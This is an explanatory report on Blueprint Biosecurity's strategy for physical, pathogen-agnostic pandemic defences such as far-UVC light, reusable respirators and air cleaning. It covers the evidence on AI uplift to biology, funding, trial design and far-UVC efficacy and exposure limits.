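# Blueprint Biosecurity's theory of change: physical defences against any airborne pandemic

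## The pandemics that Blueprint Biosecurity plans for

Blueprint Biosecurity is a US nonprofit that works on physical defences against pandemics. Jake Swett, who trained in physics and nanotechnology, founded it in 2023. It works mostly on three technologies: far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in occupied rooms; personal protective equipment (PPE), especially reusable respirators for workers who cannot stay at home; and glycol vapours, which may disinfect air at low concentrations. None of them depends on knowing which germ is spreading. Such defences are called pathogen-agnostic, meaning that they work against many or all germs, including ones nobody has yet identified.

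A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its actions lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Blueprint's starts from a pandemic that spreads through the air and outruns vaccines. Research and published plans should bring neglected defences into use before such a pandemic begins, so that the germ infects too few people to keep spreading. The starting point matters because, if medicines could arrive in time, there would be much less reason to change the air in ordinary buildings.

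### From the Apollo Program to Blueprint

Before the Covid-19 pandemic Swett worked on nanotechnology at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. In Roots of Progress' *Jake Swett*, a profile in his own words, he recalls applying it to a membrane for desalinating water, which worked but cost a hundred times too much to be practical. During the pandemic he led the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a technology plan from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US officials. (Founders Pledge's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a charity adviser's recommendation to donors, has him helping to lead it.)

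According to Founders Pledge, the president's science adviser said the plan helped inspire the Biden administration's American Pandemic Preparedness Plan and a budget request of about $88 billion. Congress did not take up the request. Swett says he started Blueprint because little progress had been made on the report's ideas.

Blueprint's largest call for proposals in 2026 on detecting new germs offered up to $5 million in total. With sums of that size, Blueprint can pay for studies and write plans, but governments, companies and larger donors would have to pay for the equipment.

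### Why medicines arrive late

An infected person breathes out tiny droplets of fluid, and more of them when talking, singing or coughing. The largest fall to the ground within a metre or two, but the smallest dry out, float for minutes or hours and drift across a room. People can then inhale them without coming near the infected person, which is called airborne transmission. Individual caution does little against it, because everyone has to breathe and most people spend most of the day in shared indoor air.

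Vaccines and drugs act later, inside the body, and they usually have to match the germ. Richard Williamson described this difficulty in *Pandemic prevention as fire-fighting* (2022), an essay he wrote for the magazine Works in Progress before joining Blueprint. About 26 families of viruses infect humans, and around half of them have no licensed vaccine against any member. Covid-19 was a fortunate case because researchers designing a vaccine against the related disease MERS had already learned how to present the virus's spike protein to the immune system. They would have no such head start against a virus from a neglected family.

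Even with that start, about eleven months passed between the first published genome of the Covid-19 virus, on 10 January 2020, and the first authorised vaccines that had completed large trials. The virus had probably been circulating for two or three months before anyone sequenced it. Williamson cites an estimate that infections in Hubei province doubled every 2.5 days early in 2020. At that rate, one new infection a day becomes millions a day in less than two months.

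Vaccine developers are trying to shorten the delay. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) aims to produce a vaccine within a hundred days of recognising a new threat, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes an AI platform that CEPI intends to use for this work, from surveillance to regulatory submission. Meeting the goal would matter a great deal, but even if infections doubled only once a week, they would multiply about 20,000-fold in a hundred days, and most of the doses would still have to be made and given after that.

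In *Ending respiratory infections*, Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) announced Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative that supports both air cleaning and preventive products that work against many viruses at once. They note that making one vaccine for each germ has never caught up with colds and influenza, partly because respiratory viruses comprise hundreds of distinct, mutating strains.

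### The comparison with fire

Williamson's essay models pandemic defence on how rich countries stopped losing their cities to fire. Active protection means putting a fire out with extinguishers, sprinklers and fire engines; the pandemic equivalents are vaccines and drugs. Detection means smoke alarms for fire and, for disease, systems that detect a new germ early. People build passive protection into a place in advance, for example with fire-resistant materials and walls that confine a blaze. Williamson puts ventilation, air filters, far-UVC and better PPE in this category. Prevention keeps a fire from starting, and corresponds to safer laboratories and tighter control over the means of making dangerous germs.

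The United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and prevention in 2014, according to a figure Williamson cites, and only $40 billion of that went to fire departments. Much of the rest went into making buildings and products safe. American fire departments still attend about 1,000 home fires a day, but these rarely spread to the house next door. Pandemic policy, by contrast, has mostly funded responses to outbreaks, the equivalent of fire departments.

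The comparison with fire codes has weak points. Fire codes had powerful backing from insurers, who bore the cost of burnt cities and lobbied for rules to contain fires. Health insurers and employers pay for some of the infections that people catch indoors, but no single industry bears the loss in the same way. Even just after the Great Fire of 1871, Chicago weakened its proposed limits on timber because working-class people did not want new homes to become more expensive. Viruses also evolve, unlike fire, but this should do little to weaken physical defences, because a filter catches a particle of a given size whatever proteins the virus inside it carries.

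### How much transmission a defence must stop

Epidemiologists express how contagious a germ is with the basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Suppose that a set of defences covers a share c of all transmission, say the share that happens in schools, offices, shops and buses, and that it cuts transmission in those places by a fraction e. The uncovered share, 1 − c, continues as before. The covered share shrinks to c(1 − e). Adding the two and multiplying by R0 gives the new reproduction number:

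R = R0(1 − ce)

An outbreak dies down if R stays below 1, which requires ce to be greater than 1 − 1/R0. For R0 = 3, close to common estimates for the first strain of the Covid-19 virus, ce has to exceed two-thirds. For R0 = 10, which is lower than the R0 of measles, ce has to exceed 0.9.

| R0 | Share covered (c) | Reduction there (e) | ce | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
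| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the second row, a perfect device that covers 60% of transmission does not stop even the milder germ, because the other 40% is enough to sustain it. A device advertised as removing 99.9% of viruses would therefore also fail at that coverage. With R0 = 10, coverage and effectiveness must both be above 90%, and few societies could reach that coverage with equipment in public buildings alone, since people also infect one another at home.

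Defences that fall short of the threshold still slow an epidemic. With R0 = 10, one case leads to 100,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection, but with R at 2.8 it leads to about 170. That leaves more time for a vaccine, though the formula somewhat overstates the defences' effect because it treats the covered and uncovered shares as fixed. Someone who escapes infection at work may catch the same virus from a relative that evening.

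### Engineered germs and the evidence on AI

All of this holds for natural germs, and in 2022 Williamson thought the next pandemic was more likely to start naturally or by accident than deliberately. In Williamson's view, an engineered pathogen, one whose properties people have deliberately altered or designed, could be far deadlier. The possibility of engineered pathogens also strengthens the case against relying on medicines. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that defences which usually work against blind evolution will fail against a "competent attacker who can see and design around them". He points to defectors' allegations that the Soviet weapons programme tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

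Attacking is also cheaper than defending, at least where the defence is a vaccine. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who heads biosecurity grant-making at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compared the costs in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population, while a researcher had made a related virus for about $100,000. That is a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or 1,000 to 1 if the attacker's true costs are ten times higher. Snyder-Beattie thinks that barriers help the defender, because a germ cannot pass through a wall and people live spread out. Barriers are not necessarily cheaper than vaccines. At the $10 price he hopes for, respirators for every American would cost over $3 billion, but a redesigned virus would not make them obsolete.

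AI may increase the number of people who can do such work. Biologists have long been reassured that it requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure part of this knowledge. The test has 322 questions, many with images, on topics such as why an experiment has gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported in 2025 that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

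Scores have since climbed. SecureBio measured 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. A revised version of the test that leaves less room for shortcuts gave almost the same result. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step up in its biological capabilities overall. The 61% comes from a variant with some safeguards switched off and excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows, which is more than an ordinary user would get.

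How much of this carries over to a real laboratory is in dispute. Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed the evidence with Wiblin in January 2026. Most studies of novices had found little sign of meaningful help. The gains appeared among people who already had training. In Anthropic's studies, biologists with PhD-level skills got little help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more from Claude 4 Opus, and nearly enough from Claude 4.5 Opus to cross the company's danger threshold. Wiblin suggested that advice would do little for people who would fail even with it or succeed without it, and would most help those in between.

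Moulange also described meeting biosecurity experts who still regard tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier, and complained that many of them had never heard of the virology test. Their doubt has some basis, because a written test cannot measure how steadily someone handles a pipette, as Moulange accepts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms, but only in simulation, so the question remains open. Evidence that people try to misuse the models is easier to find. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while seeking help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, though the disclosure does not establish what they could have done with that help.

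As of the end of 2026, AI probably makes trained people more capable, but nobody has measured by how much outside controlled studies. Its value to beginners seems unproven. The studies of novices that Moulange reviewed predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate that value. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026 at 1–2% and expected the annual risk to rise.

### What Blueprint says about AI, and what its allies say

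Blueprint's own statements are more restrained. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Aman Patel, the organisation's deputy director for PPE, write that progress in synthetic biology and AI "may also provide bad actors with new capabilities", but they give no probability and name no model. Most of the paper is about how the US government spends its biodefence money. They object to the "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each countermeasure needs its own development cycle, often lasting years and costing billions of dollars. They also object to a rule that ties one large fund to an official list of known threats. Swett does not mention AI in the Roots of Progress profile. The mission stated there is to make indoor air as free of germs as drinking water is in rich countries, and the disaster motivating it is Covid-19.

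The organisations around Blueprint go further. Founders Pledge warns that AI and advances in the life sciences may soon let malicious actors engineer pandemics far worse than any before, and that the worst of these could end modern civilisation. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for the training organisation and grant-maker BlueDot Impact, ranks AI-enabled engineered pathogens above natural ones as the main concern. It argues that AI speeds up attack more than defence, because respirators and air-cleaning equipment have to be manufactured and installed. Snyder-Beattie wants his programme in place within about two and a half years. Asked whether AI set that deadline, he answered "possibly", adding that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint.

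So a reader who distrusts the AI forecasts has reason to discount the claims about urgency, and perhaps those about extinction, but the argument from natural pandemics and slow vaccines doesn't depend on those forecasts.

### The four pillars, and what lies outside them

Snyder-Beattie's "four pillars" programme covers PPE, "biohardening" (making buildings safe from germs), early detection, and medical countermeasures. It overlaps heavily with Blueprint's work.

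| Part of fire safety | Counterpart in a pandemic | Place in the four pillars | Blueprint's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection | Vaccines and drugs | Medical countermeasures | Outside its main areas |
| Detection | Surveillance for new germs | Early detection | Research funding since 2026 |
| Passive protection | Clean air and respirators | PPE and biohardening | Its three main areas |
| Prevention | Laboratory safety, control of materials | None | Outside its main areas |

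Snyder-Beattie and Blueprint differ mostly in the disasters they plan for. Snyder-Beattie designs for catastrophes that kill nearly everyone they infect, and estimates a 1–3% risk of human extinction from biology within our lifetimes. In such a catastrophe, the physical pillars keep society alive until medicines are ready, and people will put up with uncomfortable masks. Blueprint also plans for emergencies, but Swett wants air cleaning in everyday use too, where its benefits against colds and influenza have to justify its use and people aren't frightened enough to tolerate much inconvenience.

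Detection is the newest part of Blueprint's work. In July 2026, Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* invited proposals for the $5 million mentioned above, which will fund metagenomic sequencing. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which pathogen to look for. In the call, Blueprint lists novel and engineered pathogens among the key drivers of pandemic risk and seeks tools that could flag sequences that look AI-designed. SecureBio's detection team helped prepare the call. Jeff Kaufman, who leads that team, describes its growth from a concept to a running system in *Transcript* (2026).

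Detection can tell people when they need to wear respirators. HIV spread for years before it caused recognisable illness, and an airborne germ that did the same could infect people before they saw any reason to wear one. Continuous air cleaning would still reduce its spread, but only in the rooms that have it.

Clean air does not protect against germs in food or water or those carried by insects, and it offers little protection where infection passes by touch or at very close range. It also cannot protect crops. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, could persist in soil and infect plants and animals. The formula above would not describe their spread, because much of the infection would come from the surroundings rather than from other people. Sealed and filtered buildings might help against them, but making such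 buildings is a much harder engineering problem than cleaning the air in a classroom.

Past pandemics suggest how much the focus on air leaves out. Williamson counts five since 1900 that each killed at least 100,000 people in the United States. Four were respiratory, three of them influenza and one Covid-19. The fifth was HIV/AIDS, which cleaner air would not have slowed.

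## How it chooses neglected technologies and moves them toward use

Blueprint cannot afford to buy the equipment itself, so it tries to change what other people study, approve and buy. Its entire 2024 spending, about $3.1 million, would have bought about 6,200 of the cheaper far-UVC lamps at $500 each, which is fewer than the number of classrooms in one large city's schools.

Blueprint Biosecurity's main tool is a report, also called a Blueprint, which the organisation's homepage describes as an "actionable plan" for vetting a high-impact defence and bringing it into use faster, but safely. After publishing one, the organisation works with partners in government, universities, industry and philanthropy to carry it out. Cause IQ's entry for the organisation, which draws on its 2024 tax filing, lists the later steps for far-UVC: studies of safety and effectiveness, then agreement among experts,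 endorsements from trusted public health bodies, practical guidance and finally large-scale adoption. Judging from the homepage, respirators and glycol vapours should follow the same path.

### Five steps

| Step | What goes in | What should come out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a defence | Reading, expert interviews | A technology worth a full plan | Others neglected it for good reasons |
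| Publish a Blueprint | Staff time, outside review | A list of open questions and how to answer them | The people with money or authority ignore it |
| Fund the missing studies | Contracts with outside researchers | Safe and effective doses, then infection rates in real buildings | Trials are too small or too weak to detect a benefit |
| Win over trusted institutions | Published results, talks with officials | Endorsements, standards, guidance | No institution sees the decision as its job |
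| Purchase and deployment | Other people's money | Equipment in enough buildings to slow a pandemic | Prices stay high, or buyers gain too little |

Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If each had a 70% chance of success after the previous one succeeded, all five would succeed about one time in six. An early failure can still be useful, though. Longview Philanthropy, which funded Blueprint's research on eye safety and air quality, expected the results to help show how much money, if any, should go to far-UVC. If a useful dose turned out to harm eyes, donors could stop funding it before anyone bought lamps in bulk.

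### What makes a technology eligible

Blueprint seems to look for technologies that work against many germs, can be used at large scale, are neglected, and face a bottleneck that a modest amount of money can remove. It is fairly open about the first criterion, since Swett and Patel object to countermeasures that work against only one germ. It is also open about scale, since its tax filing states large-scale adoption as the goal, although its homepage does not define "high-impact".

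Neglect and a removable bottleneck are inferred criteria, drawn mostly from the case for far-UVC that Richard Williamson, by then Blueprint's research director, made in *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025). He writes that most people have never heard of the technology, and that a handful of research questions must be answered before trusted institutions will have confidence in it. An organisation of Blueprint's size can help answer those questions, but it could do little for a technology that needed a billion-dollar factory.

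Air filters work against any airborne germ and could go into most buildings, yet they are not among Blueprint's three main areas. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on indoor air at the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, argues in *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* that other people are already solving the remaining problems with filters, such as noise. That fits the idea that Blueprint favours neglected technologies. Respirators fit less neatly, because many companies make them, and the neglected part is having enough reusable ones ready before an emergency. For glycol vapours, the tax filing describes desk research, expert interviews and reports, so Blueprint appears to do some small-scale screening before it commits to a larger programme. Criteria inferred from the technologies Blueprint chose will tend to fit them, so a list of the candidates it turned down would be a better test.

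### Why companies have not paid for the evidence

Far-UVC lamps can be sold for use in offices, schools and nightclubs without the kind of approval that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drugs on the strength of clinical trials. Williamson points out that this makes the lamps easy to buy but hard to trust, because no regulator vouches for them.

Companies have little incentive to run the trials themselves, because a lamp maker that shows far-UVC prevents infections has shown it for its rivals' lamps as well. A firm that pays for a trial alone comes out ahead only if its own share of the industry's extra profits exceeds the cost. Suppose a $10 million trial raises profits by $30 million, shared equally among five firms. The industry would come out $20 million ahead, but the firm that paid would gain only $6 million in profits and so lose $4 million overall. The firms could split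 the bill, but each would do better by leaving it to the others. Few have money to spare in any case. The far-UVC companies that Kleinwaks has dealt with were typically close to failure.

Williamson adds that nobody coordinates researchers, manufacturers and the institutions whose approval matters, so academic groups work separately on whatever interests them. Blueprint wants to do this coordination.

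### From a report to a trial

*Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025) took nearly two years to produce and drew on a literature review and hundreds of interviews with experts. Founders Pledge had expected it in the autumn of 2024. Blueprint released a preprint on 10 March 2025, asked the public for comments over the following month, recruited more outside reviewers and published the final version in June. In *Lighting The Way*, Huang (2025) counts ten recommendations in the report, ranging from research and exposure standards to public procurement and building codes.

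The preprint is 266 pages long, so the busy people it is meant to persuade may not read it all. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a 2025 forum post, recommends the report. It was written by someone who had managed Covid-19 programmes for a health department serving 400,000 people, but who relied on a quick skim of the report and on Williamson's essay.

Williamson likens the planned order of research to the phases of drug trials. Phases I and II establish whether a drug is safe and what dose to give. For far-UVC, the equivalent is to measure the doses needed in real applications and fill the remaining gaps in knowledge about how the light affects living tissue and air chemistry. Phase III tests whether the drug helps patients, and the equivalent is a set of trials that count infections in real buildings.

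Those trials are hard to do cheaply. Far-UVC treats the air of a whole room, so researchers cannot give it to one pupil and withhold it from the next. They have to assign whole schools, wards or nursing homes by chance, which makes the study a cluster-randomised trial. People in one building tend to catch the same germs, so each additional person there adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of people by

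1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per building and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their outcomes are. With 50 people per building and ρ = 0.05, the trial needs about 3.5 times as many people as one that assigns individuals.

One good reason to settle the dose first is that a large trial with weak lamps could find no benefit and leave everyone unsure whether stronger ones would have worked. Such a result could also do damage outside science. Kleinwaks describes an industry sales representative who feared that a large but loosely controlled study would show no effect, because investors and the engineers who advise building managers read such studies.

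The comparison with drugs fails after Phase III, because the FDA has to rule on a drug company's application but no institution has to act on a successful far-UVC trial.

### The AIR programme and its contracts

Blueprint announced its Airborne Infection Resilience (AIR) programme on 31 March 2025, between the preprint and the final report. According to a directory entry on Blueprint, AIR is a multi-year effort to coordinate research, plan randomised trials, commission safety studies and prepare guidance on deployment. That spring, Blueprint advertised for a director to run the programme and a director of government affairs.

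Outside researchers do most of the research, which Blueprint commissions through calls for proposals. Academic grants usually support questions that researchers have chosen, but Blueprint starts with a gap in the evidence and looks for someone to fill it. In its first call, according to Longview, Blueprint asked for experiments on whether far-UVC irritates the eye, at what level, by what mechanism and for how long, along with models to predict the effect. The answers are directly relevant to exposure limits, which Longview wants set as high as is safe because more light inactivates more germs.

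Blueprint's calls for proposals can be narrow. The *EXHALE Request for Proposals* (2025) offered up to $1 million, divided among several teams, to measure how much far-UVC inactivates viruses in droplets that people have breathed out. It excluded computer models, other wavelengths, and tests in liquid or on surfaces. Teams had to finish within 12 months, preferably sooner. Anyone who introduced a winning team that would not otherwise have applied could claim $200.

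Blueprint posted the call on 18 June 2025 and announced the recipients four months later, in October, which is quick for research funding. One recipient was Josh Santarpia of the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC, *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*, 2025). The next stage, a call for trial protocols, has also begun. In January 2026, Nnadi asked other researchers for advice on an application to it (*Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, 2026).

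EXHALE's winners work under milestone-based contracts, so Blueprint pays them as they complete agreed stages. If a team stalls, Blueprint can stop paying and spend the remaining money elsewhere. Such contracts work better for measurements the funder can specify in advance than for open-ended research.

### Money and backers

According to Cause IQ, Blueprint had revenue of $1,832,186 and expenses of $3,095,622 in 2024, with ten employees. Its assets of $819,848 would have covered about three months of spending at that rate. Grants from 2023 may explain why it spent more than it took in. It has evidently raised far more since, because its 2026 funding call on detecting new germs alone offered up to $5 million.

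The largest grant in the available records came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It recommended $50,000 in August 2023, when Blueprint was new, and $900,000 in October 2024, recorded in *Blueprint Biosecurity general support*. The second grant equals about half of Blueprint's revenue for that year. That is a lot to depend on from one funder, particularly one whose biosecurity strategy overlaps so heavily with Blueprint's. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Blueprint Biosecurity* lists about $78,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024.

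Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, recommends Blueprint because of its team, its focus on catastrophic pandemics, and experts' view that it could shape policy on PPE and germicidal light. It also thought the young organisation could make good use of more money. The recommendation predates the far-UVC Blueprint, so it is based on the team and its plans rather than on results.

Longview made a narrower case after looking more closely at the work. It had read some of Blueprint's internal notes and found them the most informative material available on some of the safety questions. It concluded that Blueprint may be the best-placed group in the world to make sure experiments on far-UVC address the questions that matter. Longview was much less sure about the technology. It thought far-UVC might prove impractical at the intensity needed to slow the worst pandemics, or that people might not adopt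 it for reasons unrelated to its safety or value.

### Price, proof and demand

One of Longview's worries was that far-UVC was too expensive for a significant share of indoor spaces. It thought companies would mostly be better placed to develop cheaper hardware than Blueprint, a nonprofit with ten employees.

Far-UVC lamps have become cheaper. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026), Jeff Kaufman replied to Damon Binder, who had argued that filters clean air more cheaply than far-UVC. Binder had based his far-UVC costs on a $2,500 lamp, but a newer one, the Aerolamp, costs $500. Kaufman compared the five-year cost of one equivalent air change per hour, which is as much cleaning as replacing all the air in the room once an hour. In a 30-square-metre room, far-UVC and the cheapest filter each cost $53. In a room eight times as large, far-UVC cost $230, while the filter cost $848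 when run at half speed to limit noise. Binder added the Aerolamp to his analysis but suspected that Kaufman had overstated how much cleaning filters lose at lower speeds.

The Aerolamp uses a design from the nonprofit OSLUV, which shows that a small organisation can help lower hardware costs, though in this case it was not Blueprint. Costs still need to fall much further. One reader of Kaufman's post calculated that an Aerolamp costs about as much as nine months' pay at Nigeria's minimum wage.

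Cheaper lamps and good trials might still not be enough to get hospitals to adopt far-UVC. Hospitals use ultraviolet robots, hydrogen peroxide vapour and advanced filters far less than they could, despite strong evidence that these work. Huang, who studies how hospitals adopt decontamination equipment, blames fragmented regulation, cautious purchasing, complicated operation and a lack of money for upkeep. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals that perform badly on infections, but the scheme gives them no guidance or funds for buying such equipment. Far-UVC should be simpler to operate because it runs continuously while people are in the room, but hospitals would still have to find the money and work out which rules apply. Huang expects it to face similar obstacles without a comprehensive policy framework, and welcomes the Blueprint's suggestions of funded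 pilot programmes and a route to accreditation.

Blueprint supplements its evidence with lobbying. An allied organisation, Blueprint Biosecurity Action, has employed an outside lobbying firm since February 2025, according to U.S. Senate records, and it hired a second firm in 2026. Cornerstone Government Affairs' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) lists the aim as finding policy and funding opportunities for respiratory protection and clean air. Three of the five lobbyists it names have worked for congressional appropriations committees, which decide how much federal agencies may spend. This partly answers Huang, although registering lobbyists does not secure an appropriation.

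The hardest objection is that far-UVC may be neglected because few buyers want it. Kleinwaks observes that far-UVC has no visible effect, whereas anyone with a particle counter can watch a filter work. A company that installs lamps bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to its employees' families and other people they meet. Ionisers, another kind of air cleaner, sell well even though the evidence for them is mixed and they produce ozone, so a shortage of trials cannot fully explain far-UVC's poor sales.

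Missing evidence does explain part of it. Businesses ask for a cost-benefit analysis, and nobody can produce a good one without knowing how many infections the lamps prevent. Government offices have told 1Day Sooner that they want more private enthusiasm before they fund research, while private buyers would feel safer with a government standard. Blueprint's studies could break that deadlock. But Kleinwaks doubts that trials would solve the problem of benefits going to other people, and suggests equipping all the public buildings in one place, such as a college town, so that most of the people who benefit are in the experiment.

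Kleinwaks also thinks it quite possible that careful research will find far-UVC almost never worth the price to a private buyer in normal times, yet invaluable in a pandemic. Governments would then have to stockpile lamps, pay to install them widely and switch them on when a pandemic began. This approach would not depend on private demand, but it would give up the everyday protection that Swett wants, and the lamps would do nothing against a germ that spread before anyone noticed it.

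## Far-ultraviolet light in occupied buildings

There is good evidence that far-UVC removes live germs from the air of a room, but much weaker evidence that fewer people then fall ill.

### How the light inactivates germs

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres. A germ's genetic material absorbs this light, and the damage stops the germ from reproducing. Most far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb much more strongly. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) review evidence that viruses lose infectivity faster at far-UVC wavelengths than absorption by their genes can explain. Viral proteins probably absorb the energy and pass it to the RNA beside them, or bond to that RNA and disable it.

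Absorption by proteins also protects people. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018) explain in *Far-UVC light* that the light cannot get through the dead outer layer of human skin but can cross a bacterium or virus, which measures at most about a micrometre. Light at 254 nanometres reaches living cells, where it can cause burns and cancer. In the eye, only a film of tears covers the living cells, so eye safety needs its own evidence.

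The usual far-UVC source is a krypton chloride lamp. It also gives off a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths, which a filter has to remove. Manufacturers use 222 nanometres because these lamps happen to emit at that wavelength, and another wavelength in the far-UVC band might be better.

### Equivalent air changes

Suppose an infected person releases S germs an hour into a room of volume V, and the air mixes quickly enough to keep the concentration C the same everywhere. Ventilation replaces the air v times an hour, removing vVC germs. The concentration settles where removal equals release, at C = S/(vV). Lamps that inactivate germs at a rate k add to the removal, so the concentration falls to S/((v + k)V). Dividing the second concentration by the first gives the share of germs that remains:

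v/(v + k)

The lamps add k = v(1/r − 1) equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), where r is the remaining share.

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues measured r at the University of Leeds for *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022). They fixed five filtered lamps to the ceiling of a 32-cubic-metre chamber, ventilated it at three air changes per hour and sprayed in the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously. After an hour they took air samples for 50 minutes, switched on either one lamp or all five, and sampled for another 50 minutes. They repeated this at three brightness settings. In the table, doses are for eight hours at a height of 1.7 metres, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), and the eACH values follow from the formula.

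| Setting | Lamps on | Peak dose | Average dose | Reduction in live bacteria | eACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 415 | 78 | 98.4% | 184 |
| High | 1 | 415 | 16.5 | 93.7% | 45 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.5 | 4.1 | 92.0% | 35 |
| Medium | 1 | 26.5 | 0.87 | 65.9% | 6 |
| Low | 5 | 2.65 | 0.41 | 28.7% | 1 |

The well-known figure of 184 eACH has a range of 128 to 322 at one standard deviation either way. The range is wide because, when so few bacteria survive, a small error in r changes k a great deal. The figure also doesn't fit the simplest theory, in which k rises in proportion to the light. Between the medium and high settings with five lamps, the average dose rose about 19-fold but eACH rose only about fivefold.

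The room results differ even more from those of bench experiments, in which researchers blow germs past a lamp and measure how many survive each dose. Buonanno and colleagues calculate that, by the bench figures, 184 eACH would have needed an average intensity of about 42 microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²), while the chamber had between 2 and 3. If the bench figures are right, the same lamps should have added only about 10 eACH. The team suggests that tumbling air may expose germs more thoroughly than the smooth flow of a bench apparatus, but nobody has established the cause.

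The case for far-UVC doesn't depend on the higher figure. In a well-mixed room, k is 3.6 times a germ's sensitivity (in cm²/mJ) times the average intensity (in µW/cm²). Buonanno and colleagues' paper reports bench sensitivities of 12.4 for a common human coronavirus and about 20 for influenza, leaving aside a small resistant share of each virus. At 0.8 µW/cm², which meets the stricter of the two main exposure limits over eight hours, those sensitivities give about 36 eACH for the coronavirus and 58 for influenza. By comparison, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least five air changes an hour in workplaces.

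Buonanno and colleagues also tested far-UVC in a room at Columbia University where staff emptied the bedding of laboratory mice. The bedding carries mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people, so the researchers had a steady supply of airborne virus without releasing any. They switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks for four months. The air contained 99.8% less infectious virus when the lamps were on.

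The room already had 36 air changes an hour, so the formula gives 14,800 eACH. But air entered near the middle of the ceiling and left mostly through a door on one side, bypassing the corner where the sampler stood. To allow for poor mixing, the researchers reduced their estimate to between 1,480 and 2,960, and the lower figure has a confidence interval from 200 to 3,600. The experiment is good evidence that far-UVC works around people doing their jobs, but it doesn't reliably show how many air changes a lamp provides.

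### From cleaner air to fewer infections

The Leeds chamber held no people, so the experiment could not measure infections. The Wells–Riley model is a common way to estimate them from air measurements. It gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−D), where D is the number of infectious doses a person inhales. D falls in proportion to the concentration of germs. Suppose that an afternoon in a room with three air changes an hour gives D = 0.5, a 39% chance of infection. Adding 35 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH) cuts the chance to about 4%, and adding 184 cuts it to 0.8%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen.

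Two people in conversation do not share well-mixed air. If breath takes ten seconds to pass from one to the other, light that provides 35 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) inactivates only about 9% of the germs in that time, and light that provides 184 eACH inactivates about 40%. Brighter light could therefore make a large difference to infection at close range, which ventilation and a filter in the corner do little to prevent.

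The size and composition of the droplets may also matter. Eadie and colleagues sprayed their bacteria in distilled water, and most of the droplets they collected were about a micrometre across. Droplets from a person's airways contain salts, mucus and protein. Because protein absorbs far-UVC, larger droplets could shield the viruses inside them. In preliminary tests, adding 1% calf serum to the water made no significant difference, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out shielding.

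Blueprint's EXHALE studies are meant to answer this. Their results should have been ready during 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. If exhaled droplets protect viruses, designers will need more light for each air change, and exposure limits will constrain them more.

### Limits for skin and eyes

Two bodies set widely used exposure limits for 222-nanometre light. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) allows 478 mJ/cm² for skin, about 20 times as much. In Works in Progress, Williamson wrote that the 98.4% reduction in the Leeds chamber was achieved within safe limits, which is true of the ACGIH skin limit but not the ICNIRP limit. The peak dose was 415 mJ/cm², 18 times the ICNIRP limit, and even the average dose was more than three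 times that limit.

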